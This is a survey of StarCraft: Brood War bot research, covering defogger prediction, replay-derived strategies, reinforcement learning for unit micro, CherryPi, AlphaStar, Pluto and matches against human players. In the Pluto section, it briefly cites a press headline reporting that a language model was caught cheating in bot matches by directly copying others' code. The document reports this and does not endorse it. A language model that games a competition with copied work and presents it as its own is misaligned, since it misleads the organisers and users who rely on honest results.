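| Defogger, 30 seconds ahead | 50% | 59% | 49% |

The best defogger setting gained 5 points. Although this is the best of nine results, it is probably a real improvement given the number of games. The bot gained the same amount when it knew the real units, so a more accurate defogger might not have helped its production any further.

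The defogger never helped with army control, and even information about the real units lowered the win rate when only this part of the bot received it. Synnaeve and colleagues had tuned the bot's rules for normal vision, and the test placed every hidden unit at the centre of its square. The estimates also fluctuated, so the army attacked when they were too low, then retreated when they rose again, losing units without gaining anything. The network's F1 for hidden units was almost twice that of the simple rule, but the bot's win rate rose by 5 points or fell by 12 depending on which part of the bot received the predictions.

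Correctly predicting an opponent's strategy does little good if a bot cannot counter it. In 100 games at AIIDE 2018, Steamhammer predicted every time that SAIDA would use a strategy based on factories, which produce Terran vehicles. According to *AIIDE 2018 what Steamhammer learned*, it later recognised that strategy in 91 of the games. It repeatedly tried openings meant to counter the strategy but won only 3 games. Its predictions came from earlier bot games, not human replays.

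### Replay snapshotting

Krištofík and Hanková, in *StarCraft strategy learning refinement using replay snapshotting* (2025), used human games to give a bot complete strategies. Their Terran bot, MisHanBot, tries to own roughly what human players owned at the same point in a game, and doesn't predict its opponent.

They started with the 34,466 STARDATA games that involved a Terran player. They kept 26,724 that lasted at most 25 minutes and in which two programs agreed on the winner. Counting both players in games between two Terrans, this gave them 28,477 examples of Terran play. They then extracted strategies in four steps:

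1. They chose the units and buildings that distinguish one strategy from another. Workers appear in every game and Valkyries in hardly any, so neither helps. They made a separate list for each opposing race.
2. For each item on the list, they calculated how many the player made per minute after the first one:

   frequency = 1,428.6 × number made / (length of game − frame of the first one).

A minute has 1,428.6 frames, so a player who made 20 tanks in the last 20,000 frames of a game has a frequency of 1.43 tanks per minute. The researchers used the K-means algorithm to sort the examples into groups with similar frequencies. They settled on five groups for games against Terran and six each against Protoss and Zerg, or 17 strategies in all. From each group, they took the 50 examples closest to the group's average game length and recorded "snapshots", which were counts of what the player owned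 at several checkpoints.

The frequencies tell a bot what to make, but the snapshots also tell it how many to have and when. These are some of the averages for a long-game strategy against Terran:

| Owned at | 4 min | 6 min | 9 min | 14 min | 18 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Siege tanks | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 15.8 |
| Goliaths | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
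| Marines | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Dropships | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Krištofík and Hanková built MisHanBot from Steamhammer, whose weakest race is Terran. They rounded the averages up to whole numbers and turned them into build orders. When a build order runs out, Steamhammer's production planner continues in the same style. At the start of a game, the bot picks one of the strategies for its opponent's race at random, favouring those that won more often in the human games. Against Terran, it picks the most successful strategy 23 percent of the time and the least successful 12 percent. It doesn't use anything it has learned about the particular opponent.

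The averages can describe an army that no player had. An average of 0.1 dropships at six minutes could mean that five of the 50 players had one, but rounding up gives the bot a target of one. The snapshots also count only what still exists, so the falling number of marines reflects deaths as well as players' decisions to stop making them. Krištofík and Hanková suggest counting everything produced up to that point instead.

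The human win rates are also hard to interpret. A player who is losing can build fewer units and buildings, which may put the game in a different group from the one that matches the player's original plan. A group's win rate could then be low partly because it includes games that players were already losing, rather than because its strategy is bad.

On 15 May 2025, MisHanBot ranked 46th of 101 active bots on the BASIL ladder, with rank C and an Elo rating of 2586. The 56 percent win rate given in the abstract covers only the last seven days. Over all 10,253 games, the bot had won 49.4 percent. It won most often against Zerg (58.0 percent) and least often against Protoss (42.8 percent).

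The paper calls this a significant improvement over the group's earlier bots. KasoBot, the Terran bot that Krištofík, Malík and colleagues described in *StarCraft agent strategic training on a large human versus human game replay*, also learned its strategies from STARDATA and was rated 2390. The Elo formula predicts that MisHanBot would win 76 percent of games between them. MisHanBot is clearly stronger, but it also has better unit control, repairs and use of special abilities than Steamhammer's Terran. Krištofík and Hanková didn't test it with Steamhammer's original build orders, so nobody knows how much of its rating comes from the snapshots. Two other bots that used strategies from STARDATA, the Zerg bot Azergo and the Protoss bot TommyBot, were rated only 2206 and 2203.

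## Bots that learn by playing

Justesen and Risi's network copied skilled players and often chose strategies that UAlbertaBot couldn't carry out. A bot that learns from its own games should avoid this mismatch, because strategies it carries out badly will lose and earn little reward. But it needs to play very many games, and it has to work out which of its many orders helped. Researchers therefore began with battles between a few units and left out the economy. Facebook later trained a network to make one kind of decision inside a complete bot, and in July 2026 tscmoo released Pluto, whose network plays the whole game.

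### Connecting the game to a learning program

In 2016, Facebook's researchers trained their networks with Torch, a machine-learning framework whose users write programs in the language Lua. Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues (2016), in *TorchCraft*, presented a library that connects Torch to StarCraft through BWAPI. TorchCraft puts a small server inside the game, and the learning program connects to it as a client:

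1. StarCraft advances, and the server collects data on each unit, such as its position, hit points, armour, weapon range, current target and the number of frames until it can fire again.
2. The server sends this data to the learning program and waits.
3. The learning program turns the data into input for a neural network, runs the network and sends back orders.
4. The server passes the orders to the game, which continues.

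Because each program waits for the other, a slow network slows the game down but never misses its turn.

TorchCraft can run in two ways. In the first, StarCraft loads it like a bot, which makes it easy to run many games at once, but the learning program has to reconnect after every match. In the second, TorchCraft attaches to a running copy of StarCraft and stays connected between matches, but in 2016 only one learning program could run this way per operating system.

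Neural networks had recently learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Synnaeve and his co-authors wanted researchers to have StarCraft's game data as well as its pixels, which would let them try many more kinds of model. Pixels show where units are, but an order such as "this marine attacks that zealot" refers to two particular units. A network that only chooses among a fixed set of buttons can't naturally express such an order.

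### Learning to win a small battle

Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues (2016), in *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies*, considered the full game too hard for the learning methods of the time. They instead trained networks on four battles: 5 marines against 5, 15 marines against 16, 15 wraiths against 17, and two dragoons and three zealots against the same group. The built-in AI controlled the enemy units and sent them to attack. The researchers estimated that a human expert could win all four battles by concentrating fire and pulling injured units back.

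The network took the state of the whole battle as input and gave new orders every 9 frames. Each unit could move in one of eight directions, stay where it was or attack any living enemy. Against 16 enemies, each unit had 25 options, so 15 marines had 25^15, or nearly 10^21, combinations of orders. To avoid comparing them all, the network chose orders for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders already given, so it had to score only 15 × 25 = 375 options. Portfolio Greedy Search, the method that Churchill and Buro tested in their combat simulator, also goes through the units one at a time.

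The reward was the damage dealt minus the damage taken, adjusted for the number of units still alive. Without this adjustment, the network would have learned mostly from the start of each battle, when all the units are shooting.

A learning program also has to try new things, usually by replacing some of its actions with random ones, but this works badly for an army. If each of 15 marines acts randomly one time in ten, all 15 follow the plan in only 0.9^15, or 21 percent, of decisions. The formation falls apart and the battle is soon lost, so the network learns very little. A change in tactics also has to last for a while before its effect shows.

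Usunier and his co-authors instead added randomness to the network itself. At the start of each battle, they randomly changed some of the numbers in its last layer and kept those changes until the battle ended. One set of changes might make all the marines favour injured targets slightly more than usual throughout the battle. Training then moved the numbers towards changes that had brought high rewards. Mathematicians call this a zero-order method because it uses only the result, without calculating how the result depends on each number. It becomes slow with millions of numbers, so the researchers trained the rest of the network with backpropagation, the standard method, which does make that calculation.

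The combined method learned useful tactics with up to 15 units, where two standard algorithms, Q-learning and REINFORCE, struggled. Its best networks won 100 percent of the battles with five marines a side and 90 percent of those with dragoons and zealots. Under a simple rule, all units advanced and attacked one enemy after another, which won 98 percent of the marine battles and 68 percent of the mixed ones. The mixed battle is better evidence for the method because the marine battle left little room for improvement over the rule. Usunier and his co-authors warned that a network could learn tactics that worked only for a particular number of units, and they set up battles of other sizes to check.

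### Which unit deserves the credit

When five marines win a battle, all five get the same reward, even if one spent the battle running away, so training also makes running away more likely. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) proposed a solution called COMA, which was built on TorchCraft.

COMA is an actor-critic method. The actor chooses a unit's orders, while a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward the team will collect from then on. To judge one unit's order, COMA compares the critic's estimate for what the team really did with the average estimate for everything that unit might have done instead, while the other units' orders stay the same. For unit *a*, this difference is called the advantage:

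A^a(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ π^a(u′ | τ^a) × Q(s, (u^−a, u′)), summed over every order u′ open to unit *a*.

Here *s* is the state of the battle, *u* is the set of orders given to all units, and *u^−a* is the same set without unit *a*'s order. *Q* is the critic's estimate. *π^a(u′ | τ^a)* is the probability that the actor would choose the order *u′* for unit *a*, given *τ^a*, which is everything the unit has seen and done so far.

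Suppose a marine has three possible orders, with these invented numbers:

| Order | Probability | Critic's estimate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the injured enemy | 50% | 10 | +3 |
| Shoot a healthy enemy | 30% | 6 | −1 |
| Walk away | 20% | 1 | −6 |

The average estimate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 7. If the marine walks away and the team wins regardless, that order still has an advantage of −6, so training makes it less likely. Subtracting the average makes the training signal less noisy, and it doesn't push the actor in any direction overall because the three advantages, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero.

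COMA uses its critic to estimate what a marine contributed. Rerunning the battle with a different order would be more direct, but the original StarCraft can't return to an earlier position. The critic takes the other units' orders as input and gives one estimate for each order the marine could receive. With five units and ten possible orders each, it would produce ten numbers per unit rather than one for each of the 100,000 combinations.

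Foerster and his co-authors also made the battles harder by limiting each unit's view to the range of its weapons. A unit could no longer target a distant enemy and move into range automatically, and it couldn't tell a dead enemy from one that had moved out of view. The critic, needed only during training, still saw everything. With five marines a side, the simple rule that won 98 percent of battles with a full view won only 66 percent under these conditions.

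Each method was trained 35 times per battle. The table gives average win rates at the end of training, all with the restricted view. "Separate critics" means each unit learned with a critic that saw only what the unit saw. The figure for this method is from the better of two versions. "Shared critic" means a critic that saw the whole battle but didn't use COMA's formula.

| Battle | Simple rule | Separate critics | Shared critic | COMA | COMA's best run |
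|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines each | 35% | 56% | 83% | 87% | 98% |
| 5 marines each | 66% | 63% | 71% | 81% | 95% |
| 5 wraiths each | 70% | 57% | 76% | 82% | 98% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots each | 63% | 27% | 39% | 47% | 65% |

COMA had the highest average win rate of the learning methods in every battle. In three of the four, most of its lead over separate critics came from sharing the critic, and the formula added 4 to 8 points. The evidence for the formula is clearest in the wraith battle, the only one where the published margins of error for COMA and the shared critic don't overlap. In the battle with dragoons and zealots, the average COMA network did much worse than the simple rule, and even the best run barely beat it. Usunier's method had won 90 percent of the time there, but with a full view of the battle.

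BiCNet, another method from 2017, lets units communicate. In Usunier's method, the first unit chooses its action before the others have chosen theirs. BiCNet passes information along the line of units in both directions, so every unit's choice can depend on all the others. *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (2017) compared it with the built-in AI, two rules (attack the weakest enemy, attack the closest) and other networks, including Usunier's. None of these opponents or baselines was human, although the paper's subtitle refers to "human-level coordination".

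Researchers kept using such battles to compare learning methods. *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2019) reused most of COMA's set-up and reported higher win rates, even though its units learned separately. This suggests that a shared critic isn't essential, but the comparison used COMA's published figures rather than new runs. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts*, judge that BiCNet and COMA "show limited generalization". Their method goes back to hand-written scripts. It divides the army into clusters of nearby units, and each cluster learns when to concentrate fire, kite or retreat. The method stores what it has learned in tables instead of a network, so a person can look up why it chose a script.

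None of these experiments shows that a bot would win more games. The networks fought a weak opponent with equal or nearly equal armies, and choosing whether to fight was not part of the task.

### Why this work moved to StarCraft II

By 2017 it was hard to compare results between papers because win rates depended heavily on the set-up. In battles with three marines on each side, the same simple rule won 74 percent of the time with a full view and 35 percent with COMA's restricted view. Each group also had to get many copies of an old Windows game running in parallel. OpenBW's source code, released in June 2017, offered a way around this.

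Less than two months later, DeepMind (2017) released PySC2, a set of Python tools for StarCraft II that uses Blizzard's official interface. PySC2 is part of SC2LE, the StarCraft II Learning Environment, which also included a Linux version of the game. Blizzard committed to releasing hundreds of thousands of replays, several times as many as in STARDATA. Brood War still had the advantage that its rules no longer changed. Blizzard warned that StarCraft II's patches might alter the replay format and delay new replay collections.

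In 2019, a group that included several of COMA's inventors published the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a standard set of small battles in StarCraft II. It fixed what each unit could see and do, so researchers could compare their methods under the same conditions. After that, researchers developing new methods for small battles had little reason to use Brood War.

The best-known program that learned to play the full game is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the sequel, StarCraft II. In December 2018, it beat the professional players TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and TLO normally played Zerg. AlphaStar could also see all visible units without moving a camera. MaNa later beat a version that had to move a camera and had trained for only seven days.

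DeepMind first trained the network behind *AlphaStar* (2019) to imitate human players, using Blizzard's replays. This alone was enough for it to beat the game's "Elite" AI in 95 percent of games. Copies of the network then played each other in a league for 14 days.

A program that trains only against the latest version of itself can keep relearning the same few strategies, because StarCraft's strategies beat each other in a circle. To prevent this, AlphaStar's league kept frozen copies of old versions as opponents, so a new version had to keep beating strategies from earlier in training. DeepMind also gave some networks special goals, such as beating one particular rival. The finished AlphaStar was a mixture of networks, chosen to be as hard as possible for the rest of the league to exploit.

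Each network in the league played up to 200 years of games in those 14 days, about 5,200 times normal speed. Brood War under BWAPI reaches about 800 frames a second, or 34 times normal speed, so matching this would have taken about 155 copies of the game running at once for each network, not counting the time the networks take to choose actions. DeepMind also used 16 of Google's TPUs, chips made for machine learning, per network. A university group working on Brood War had neither the hardware nor a game company's help.

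In October 2019, DeepMind (2019) presented a version that could play all three races, with a separate network for each. It had to use a camera view, obeyed stricter limits on how often it could act and played against people on Blizzard's official server. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that the network's choices also depended on human games, because it received a summary of a human player's strategy, such as a build order.

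### CherryPi: a network that chooses the strategy

Facebook had computers on DeepMind's scale but used them for a narrower problem. Its Zerg bot, CherryPi, consisted of modules that shared information, such as the current build order, through a "blackboard". In principle, a trained network could replace any module without changes to the others. Facebook's *Overview of TorchCraftAI* describes the platform that grew out of CherryPi. The platform also included small practice games and tutorials on training networks to place buildings and to fight.

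CherryPi's most important network, described in *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (Gehring, Ju and colleagues, 2018), chose among 25 build orders that people had written. Each build order was a set of rules for a whole game, covering which units to make, when to expand and whether to attack. In 2017, CherryPi used the UCB1 rule to pick one before each game. The new network could also switch to another during a game.

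Every five seconds, the network received the number of each side's units by type, the bot's resources and technology, the time, the map, the enemy's race and the current build order. Its memory let it take earlier observations into account. For each build order, it estimated the bot's probability of winning after switching to it. To avoid constant switching, the bot changed only if the best estimate was at least 0.01 higher than the one for the current build order. It also didn't switch before the sixth minute unless it detected an early attack, because a new build order takes time to have any effect.

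Gehring and his co-authors trained the network in two stages. In the first, the bot played 2.8 million games, switching build orders at random every 8, 10 or 13 minutes on average. This produced 3.3 million switches, each with a known result. In the second stage, the bot mostly used the network to choose build orders but still made one random switch per game, and the network learned from the results.

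If these games lasted about 12 minutes on average, as at AIIDE 2021, the first stage alone contained about 65 years of play. That is a third of what one AlphaStar network trained on, and Facebook used it to train a single decision that comes up about once per game. The number of games alone doesn't explain why AlphaStar learned so much more. AlphaStar received feedback on everything it did, while hand-set rules determined most of CherryPi's play.

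The researchers tested four versions of the network. Two of them remembered enemy units that had gone out of sight, and two had the extra task of guessing the enemy's true army during training. This table gives the range of their results:

| Opponents | One build order all game | With switching |
|---|---|---|
| About 55 bots used in training | 79.3% | 87.8–88.8% |
| A version of Locutus not used in training | 38.7% | 57.9–63.5% |
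| A version of McRave not used in training | 55.6% | 69.3–72.5% |

Switching nearly halved the number of losses against the training bots. The improvement against the other two bots is more impressive, although the network had trained against different versions of both. The extra task made no clear difference to the win rate. Similarly, better guesses about hidden units from Facebook's defogger helped the bot only a little.

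The gain in a tournament was probably smaller. The test started with each build order equally often, and the bot without switching had to keep it until the end, even if it was a terrible choice against that opponent. In a tournament, CherryPi would soon have learned to start with a better one. Gehring and his co-authors also didn't compare the network with hand-written switching rules, so their test shows that switching helps, but not that switching well requires a neural network.

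CherryPi finished second at AIIDE 2018, behind SAIDA, after winning SSCAIT the winter before. According to TorchCraftAI's blog, the tournament version won only 17 percent of its games against SAIDA in internal tests. After the tournament, the team added a new opening and retrained the network, this time with SAIDA among its opponents, and the new version won 55 to 60 percent. This shows how quickly the team could prepare for a known opponent, but nobody measured the effects of the opening and the training separately.

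The blog also follows the network's estimate of CherryPi's chance of winning through one of these games. Four minutes in, the estimate fell when CherryPi detected SAIDA's first military units and that SAIDA was about to expand. It stabilised a minute later, once CherryPi's hydralisks (Zerg units that shoot) had held off SAIDA's vultures. SAIDA destroyed CherryPi's second base in the eleventh minute, but the hydralisks surrounded and defeated the attacking army. CherryPi then switched to a build order with more varied units, and by 17:30 the network put its chance of winning high.

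In November 2018 the team released all its code. Facebook AI Research's *Hello, Github!* described the release as a way to give back to the bot authors whose work the team had used. The blog's last post, from 20 February 2019, introduced CherryVis, which builds on OpenBW's replay viewer and shows a bot's internal estimates next to the game. The project seems to have ended soon afterwards. Other bot authors could still use the code, but few had enough computing power to train on millions of games.

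### Evolving a network instead

*NeuroPAL* (O'Connor, Lee and Parker, 2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm to try to reduce the computation needed for learning. Its network makes the macro decisions, and code adapted from Steamhammer carries them out.

They used NEAT, a method from the early 2000s that changes a network's structure as well as the strength of its connections. NEAT has each network in a population play, then creates the next generation from the more successful ones, with random changes. It compares each network mainly with similar ones, so that a new structure has time to improve before competing with the rest.

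In each frame, the network receives one 32-by-32-tile section of the map and some statistics about the economy and the armies. Of its 70 outputs, 56 stand for things a Terran player can produce or research, 12 stand for general commands such as attacking, defending or scouting, and two give a position on the map.

A network's score after a few games depends a lot on luck. If a network really wins half its games, the margin of error for its win rate is 31 percentage points after 10 games and 14 after 50. Playing 50 games every time would be slow, so O'Connor and his co-authors used punctuated anytime learning (PAL). For 15 generations, each network plays 10 games, and in the next generation each plays 50. The long test then adjusts the scores from the short ones:

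adjusted score = score in 10 games × (own score in the last long test / best score in that test).

If a network scores 8,000 in a lucky short test but scored half as much as the best network in the last long test, its adjusted score is 4,000. The adjustment reduces the effect of luck.

The bots trained only as Terran against the built-in Terran AI on one map, Benzene. The researchers write that NeuroPAL's networks played effectively within 20,000 evaluations, while NEAT alone needed at least 40,000. They conclude that PAL cuts training time by about half. But according to their graph's caption, NeuroPAL reached a similar score with only 20 percent fewer evaluations. The graph also compares ten runs of NeuroPAL with a single run of NEAT.

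Evaluation counts may also understate how many games NeuroPAL plays. If one evaluation means testing one network, NeuroPAL plays an average of (15 × 10 + 50) / 16 = 12.5 games per evaluation, compared with 10 for ordinary NEAT. It would play 37.5 percent fewer games than NEAT if it needed half as many evaluations, but the same number if it needed only 20 percent fewer, because 0.8 × 12.5 = 10.

It is also unclear how well the networks played, because O'Connor and his co-authors report scores instead of win rates. A network earned 1,000 points for each army unit it produced and 100 for each enemy unit it killed, so it could raise its score considerably by making more marines, whether or not it won. They also saw networks build walls of supply depots and occasionally place barracks next to the enemy's base, a risky opening that human players use too. A network that chooses positions on the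 map will sometimes put a barracks there by accident, so one would need to know how often this happened and whether it led to wins. Even a high win rate would be modest evidence of skill, since UAlbertaBot's scripted dragoon rush beat the built-in Terran AI in all 100 games of Justesen and Risi's test.

### Pluto: one network for the whole game

*Pluto* is the Brood War bot most similar to AlphaStar. According to its project page, a single neural network, trained by self-play, controls both macro and micro for all three races, and "there is no scripted play". AlphaStar had a separate network for each race. Pluto's network makes about four decisions a second and controls mining, building, scouting and fighting, whereas CherryPi's network chose among strategies every five seconds and hand-written code did the rest.

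Pluto's network runs on an NVIDIA graphics card, in the separate 64-bit program that gets around StarCraft's memory limit. This program exchanges data with the bot's 32-bit module through pipes, direct connections between programs on the same computer. The network needs about 2.5 gigabytes of the card's memory, more than half the memory a 32-bit program can address. If the 64-bit program can't start, the bot posts the reason in the game's chat and leaves after about ten seconds. If the 64-bit program fails during a game, StarCraft closes and the tournament software records a crash.

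The network takes about 15 milliseconds to make a decision, and it makes one every 6 frames, which is every 252 milliseconds at the Fastest setting (42 milliseconds per frame). It is therefore running only 6 percent of the time, and the game could run at about 17 times normal speed if nothing else slowed it down. Pluto removes the game's speed limit to take advantage of this.

Pluto could lose tournament games on a slow graphics card. Under CoG 2023 rules, a bot loses once 320 frames have taken more than 55 milliseconds each. On a card four times slower, every decision would take 60 milliseconds. If the game had to wait for each decision, Pluto would reach the limit after 320 × 6 = 1,920 frames and lose in the second minute. Most bots don't use a graphics card, so organisers who want to include Pluto may need different computers.

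Deciding four times a second also makes Pluto react more like a human than most bots, which can respond in every frame. If an enemy appears just after a decision, Pluto can't respond until the next one, a quarter of a second later, and the order then takes a few more frames to arrive. AlphaStar's average delay was 350 milliseconds. Unlike a human player, though, Pluto gets exact data about every visible unit and never has to move a camera or aim a mouse.

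Like many hand-written bots, Pluto keeps a file for each opponent with its wins and losses for every opening. It uses this record to help choose an opening, treating the choice as a bandit problem. Users can edit the numbers to make the bot prefer a particular opening. Tournament software copies the file from game to game, so Pluto can adapt to an opponent even though its network stays the same. The openings in the file have names, so a person may have defined them, much as AlphaStar's strategies came from human games. The claim that nothing is scripted probably means that the network decides how to carry out an opening, not that it invented the whole list.

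Some press reports have nevertheless called Pluto a human-written bot, including *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That article covers matches between Pluto and bots written by language models. A person wrote Pluto's training program, but the bot's play comes from the trained network. Readers of such reports could easily mistake a result against Pluto for a comparison with hand-written rules.

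Much less is known about how tscmoo trained Pluto. The project page doesn't list the engine, the hardware, the number of games or the reward, and there seems to be no paper. OpenBW is the most likely engine, since tscmoo wrote it partly to make machine learning easier than it was with the original game. It is also unclear whether Pluto trained only against its latest version or, like AlphaStar, against many older ones. If it played only its latest version, it might have forgotten how to beat unusual strategies that its recent opponents no longer used.

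Other researchers therefore can't repeat the training or work out what it cost. The page gives no ladder results and still describes the bot as a "binary beta", so users can download the compiled program but not its source code, and nobody can inspect the code for cheating. Testing how well Pluto plays is much easier, because anyone with StarCraft 1.16.1 and an NVIDIA card from the past ten years can run it.

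## Matches against human players

Nobody seems to have published a match between Pluto and a ranked or professional player, and *Pluto*'s own page reports no games against people. There also seem to be no documented matches between strong players and SAIDA, Stardust or PurpleWave. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2010 to 2017, when good players nearly always beat the bots. These are the full games with known scores:

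| Year | Human side | Bots | Games | Won by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Ben Weber, a strong amateur | Overmind | 3 | 3 |
| 2015 | Djem5, one of the best players outside Korea | tscmoo, ZZZKBot, UAlbertaBot | 7 | 7 |
| 2018 (published) | 15 novices | 18 bots from 2011–2015 | 90 | 65 |
| 2018 (published) | 15 medium players | the same 18 | 90 | 83 |
| 2018 (published) | 15 experts | the same 18 | 90 | 89 |
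| 2017 | a novice | ZZZKBot, tscmoo, MJBot | 3 | 1 |
| 2017 | a middle-level player | the same three | 3 | 0 |
| 2017 | Song Byung-gu, a professional | the same three and CherryPi | 4 | 4 |

### Exhibition games at the competitions

The first AIIDE competition, in 2010, included an exhibition match between top bots and an expert player. The player was almost certainly Oriol Vinyals, whom Gizmodo's *Can a machine beat a human at StarCraft* names as the winner. EIS Blog's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010) calls the player =DoGo= and The Escapist calls him Oriol, but both mention that he had competed in the World Cyber Games, an international tournament, in 2001. Vinyals belonged to the Berkeley team that had built Overmind, and he later led DeepMind's work on AlphaStar. He won "easily" after a brief struggle. His opponents included Krasi0, the runner-up, but the reports don't give a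 full score. Vinyals expected bots to be among the top 5 percent of players within two or three years, which proved too optimistic.

Weber, the organiser, then tested a claim by the games site Kotaku that most casual players would lose to these bots. EIS Blog's *Man vs Bot* describes how Weber, who considered himself a hardcore player but nowhere near professional, beat Overmind once with each race. He also won 2–1 against MimicBot in a simplified version of the game. Weber was too good to represent casual players, but Kotaku was probably wrong, since the novices in the table won 72 percent of their games, mostly against newer bots.

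Organisers held more of these matches in the following years. TU Dortmund's *10 Bots* (2011) mentions a demonstration game at CIG 2011 against JiHoon Seo, a professional from the Korean team CJ Entus. Churchill lists matches at AIIDE in 2012 and 2014. Neither source gives the scores.

At AIIDE 2015, Djem5, a Russian Protoss player, beat tscmoo 3–0 in a best-of-five match and beat ZZZKBot and UAlbertaBot 2–0 each in best-of-three matches. *StarCraft bots* points out that elite Korean players are much stronger than Djem5.

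The bots Tscmoo and Krasi0 played people on the ICCup server. According to the 2015 report of the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, they beat players ranked D and even some ranked C. But after a game or two, these players learned to exploit the bots' small mistakes and won most of the remaining games.

### Forty-five players and one professional

Kim, Kim and colleagues ran the largest test, reported in *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (2018). They chose 18 bots that had done well at AIIDE between 2011 and 2015, and recruited 45 people in three groups of 15. Each person played one game against each of six bots, with five-minute breaks, and rated every opponent. Each bot faced five people from each group.

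The experts lost 1 of their 90 games. If those games were independent, the bots' true win rate against such players would be at most about 6 percent. Most of the experts qualified by winning at least 70 percent of their games on Blizzard's server, and only four had held a semi-professional licence or trained with a professional team. The division between novices and medium players is less certain, because the researchers sorted 26 of those 30 people by watching them play a single test game.

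The six bots from 2015 won 15 of their 90 games against people, compared with 18 of 180 for the older bots. The difference may reflect real progress, but it is small enough to be luck. The players' ratings of the bots showed no clear improvement over the five years and had almost no correlation (0.05) with how often the bots beat each other. People rated Skynet highly, for example, although it did badly against newer bots. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that bot tournaments don't produce bots that people consider good. But a bot can be harder to beat even if people dislike how it plays.

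On 31 October 2017, Sejong University in Seoul held a match between people and StarCraft AI. The Korea Times (2017) announced it as the first of its kind, but one had already taken place at AIIDE in 2010. The professional player was Song Byung-gu, who had won the World Cyber Games in 2007. In *AI still has long way to go*, Lee (2017) reports that Song beat MJBot, the university's own bot, in about ten minutes and each of the other three bots in less than six. Song admitted he had been nervous before the first game. MJBot's developers had designed it to play against people, but it had lost most of its practice games against 20 human players before the match.

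The two weaker players did worse. Čertický and colleagues report that the novice lost to ZZZKBot and tscmoo, and beat MJBot only because a bug kept the bot from finishing the game. The middle-level player lost all three games. Medium players in the larger study lost only 8 percent of their games, and at that rate three straight losses would happen about once in 2,000 attempts. Either this player was weaker than the study's medium group, or the 2017 bots were considerably better than the older ones.

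Song thought people might start losing to bots within three or four years if technology companies put more staff on the problem. A year later, after SAIDA won AIIDE, Churchill told MIT Technology Review that bots could beat some amateurs but "we aren't even close" to the top professionals. Bots have improved a lot since then, and AlphaStar has beaten professionals at StarCraft II, so a Brood War bot might now beat professionals too, though nobody seems to have tested this.

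### How people beat the bots

In the first of three games against tscmoo, which played Zerg, Djem5 attacked early with zealots. Tscmoo had built its stationary defences, called sunken colonies, at its second base. Djem5 realised that the zealots could run past them into the main base, where they killed the workers and crippled tscmoo's economy. According to the competition report, most bots would have stopped to attack the colonies.

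In the second game, tscmoo again had only stationary defences at its second base when Djem5's zealots arrived, and it lost again. This was partly the organisers' fault, because they had forgotten to copy the file where tscmoo records its results. The bot therefore had no record that its strategy had just failed. In the tournament, it could have switched strategies.

The third game lasted longer. Tscmoo got three bases running and built a large army of hydralisks. About halfway through, Djem5 sent zealots to the second base, saw hydralisks and sunken colonies there, and took the zealots to the third base instead. The hydralisks followed, but too late to save it.

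The armies then met several times in the middle of the map. Before each fight, tscmoo ran a combat simulation to avoid losing units unnecessarily, a method that had helped it win the tournament. When the simulation predicted a defeat, the hydralisks ran away in different directions, which weakened a strong army by scattering it and made it easy to drive back. Djem5 destroyed the third base again, added dragoons and high templar, and used the templar's psionic storms, which damage everything in an area, to break through the last defences.

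UAlbertaBot lost for similar reasons. In one game, Djem5 placed a row of zealots in front of some dragoons. UAlbertaBot's zealots couldn't get through to the dragoons and wandered around, because StarCraft's path-finding doesn't account for units standing in the way. In the other, the bot's simulator ignored an upgrade that had increased the dragoons' range, so its marines repeatedly walked too close and died. ZZZKBot made the same very early zergling attack in both of its games. Djem5 spotted the first attack with a scouting worker, stopped it with photon cannons, and did the same in the second game.

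People also look for such fixed reactions. Čertický and colleagues describe a player who noticed that a bot's unit chased a zergling whenever one came close. The player ran the zergling past the bot's whole army and led that army around the map until the player's own army was ready for the final attack. The bot may have correctly calculated that its army could beat one zergling, but it could not detect that the chase was wasting time.

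Good players don't need several games against a bot to find a weakness. In the study by Kim and colleagues, nobody played the same bot twice, and the experts still won almost every game. Most experts complained that the bots scouted but then kept to their original plan and built units that didn't suit the opponent's army. Players also complained that bots fought on bad terrain and gave up important positions to avoid small losses.

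### Speed and exact control

Bots do best when a fight depends on handling units quickly. Weber also played small battles with equal armies against FreSCBot, which had won AIIDE's two combat events in 2010. The bot won six of the eight battles on flat ground, but Weber won all three on maps with more complicated terrain, which he used to his advantage.

Overmind first beat Vinyals in practice by exploiting a brief mistake. *Skynet meets the Swarm* reports that Vinyals was using goliaths (Terran walkers) to hold off the bot's mutalisks (Zerg flyers) when he moved the goliaths slightly out of position for a few seconds. The mutalisks immediately flew through the gap and killed his workers, and he never recovered. A human opponent might have missed the gap while looking at another part of the map. But Overmind needed dozens of test games to get this win, and its developers later found that early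 attacks beat it easily.

No Brood War match seems to have had an agreed limit on how many actions a bot could take. AIIDE has banned some tricks that BWAPI makes possible, such as sliding buildings across the map or walking ground units over walls, but it has not banned giving a high number of orders. At Sejong, the Norwegian bot tscmoo performed 19,000 actions a minute, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*, compared with up to 600 for top players.

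That is about 13 actions per frame. The comparison exaggerates the bot's advantage, because a person can select 12 marines and move them all with one click, while a bot that commands its units one at a time needs 12 orders. Many of a bot's orders may also repeat earlier ones. Song won despite the difference, so tscmoo's speed didn't make up for its poor decisions.

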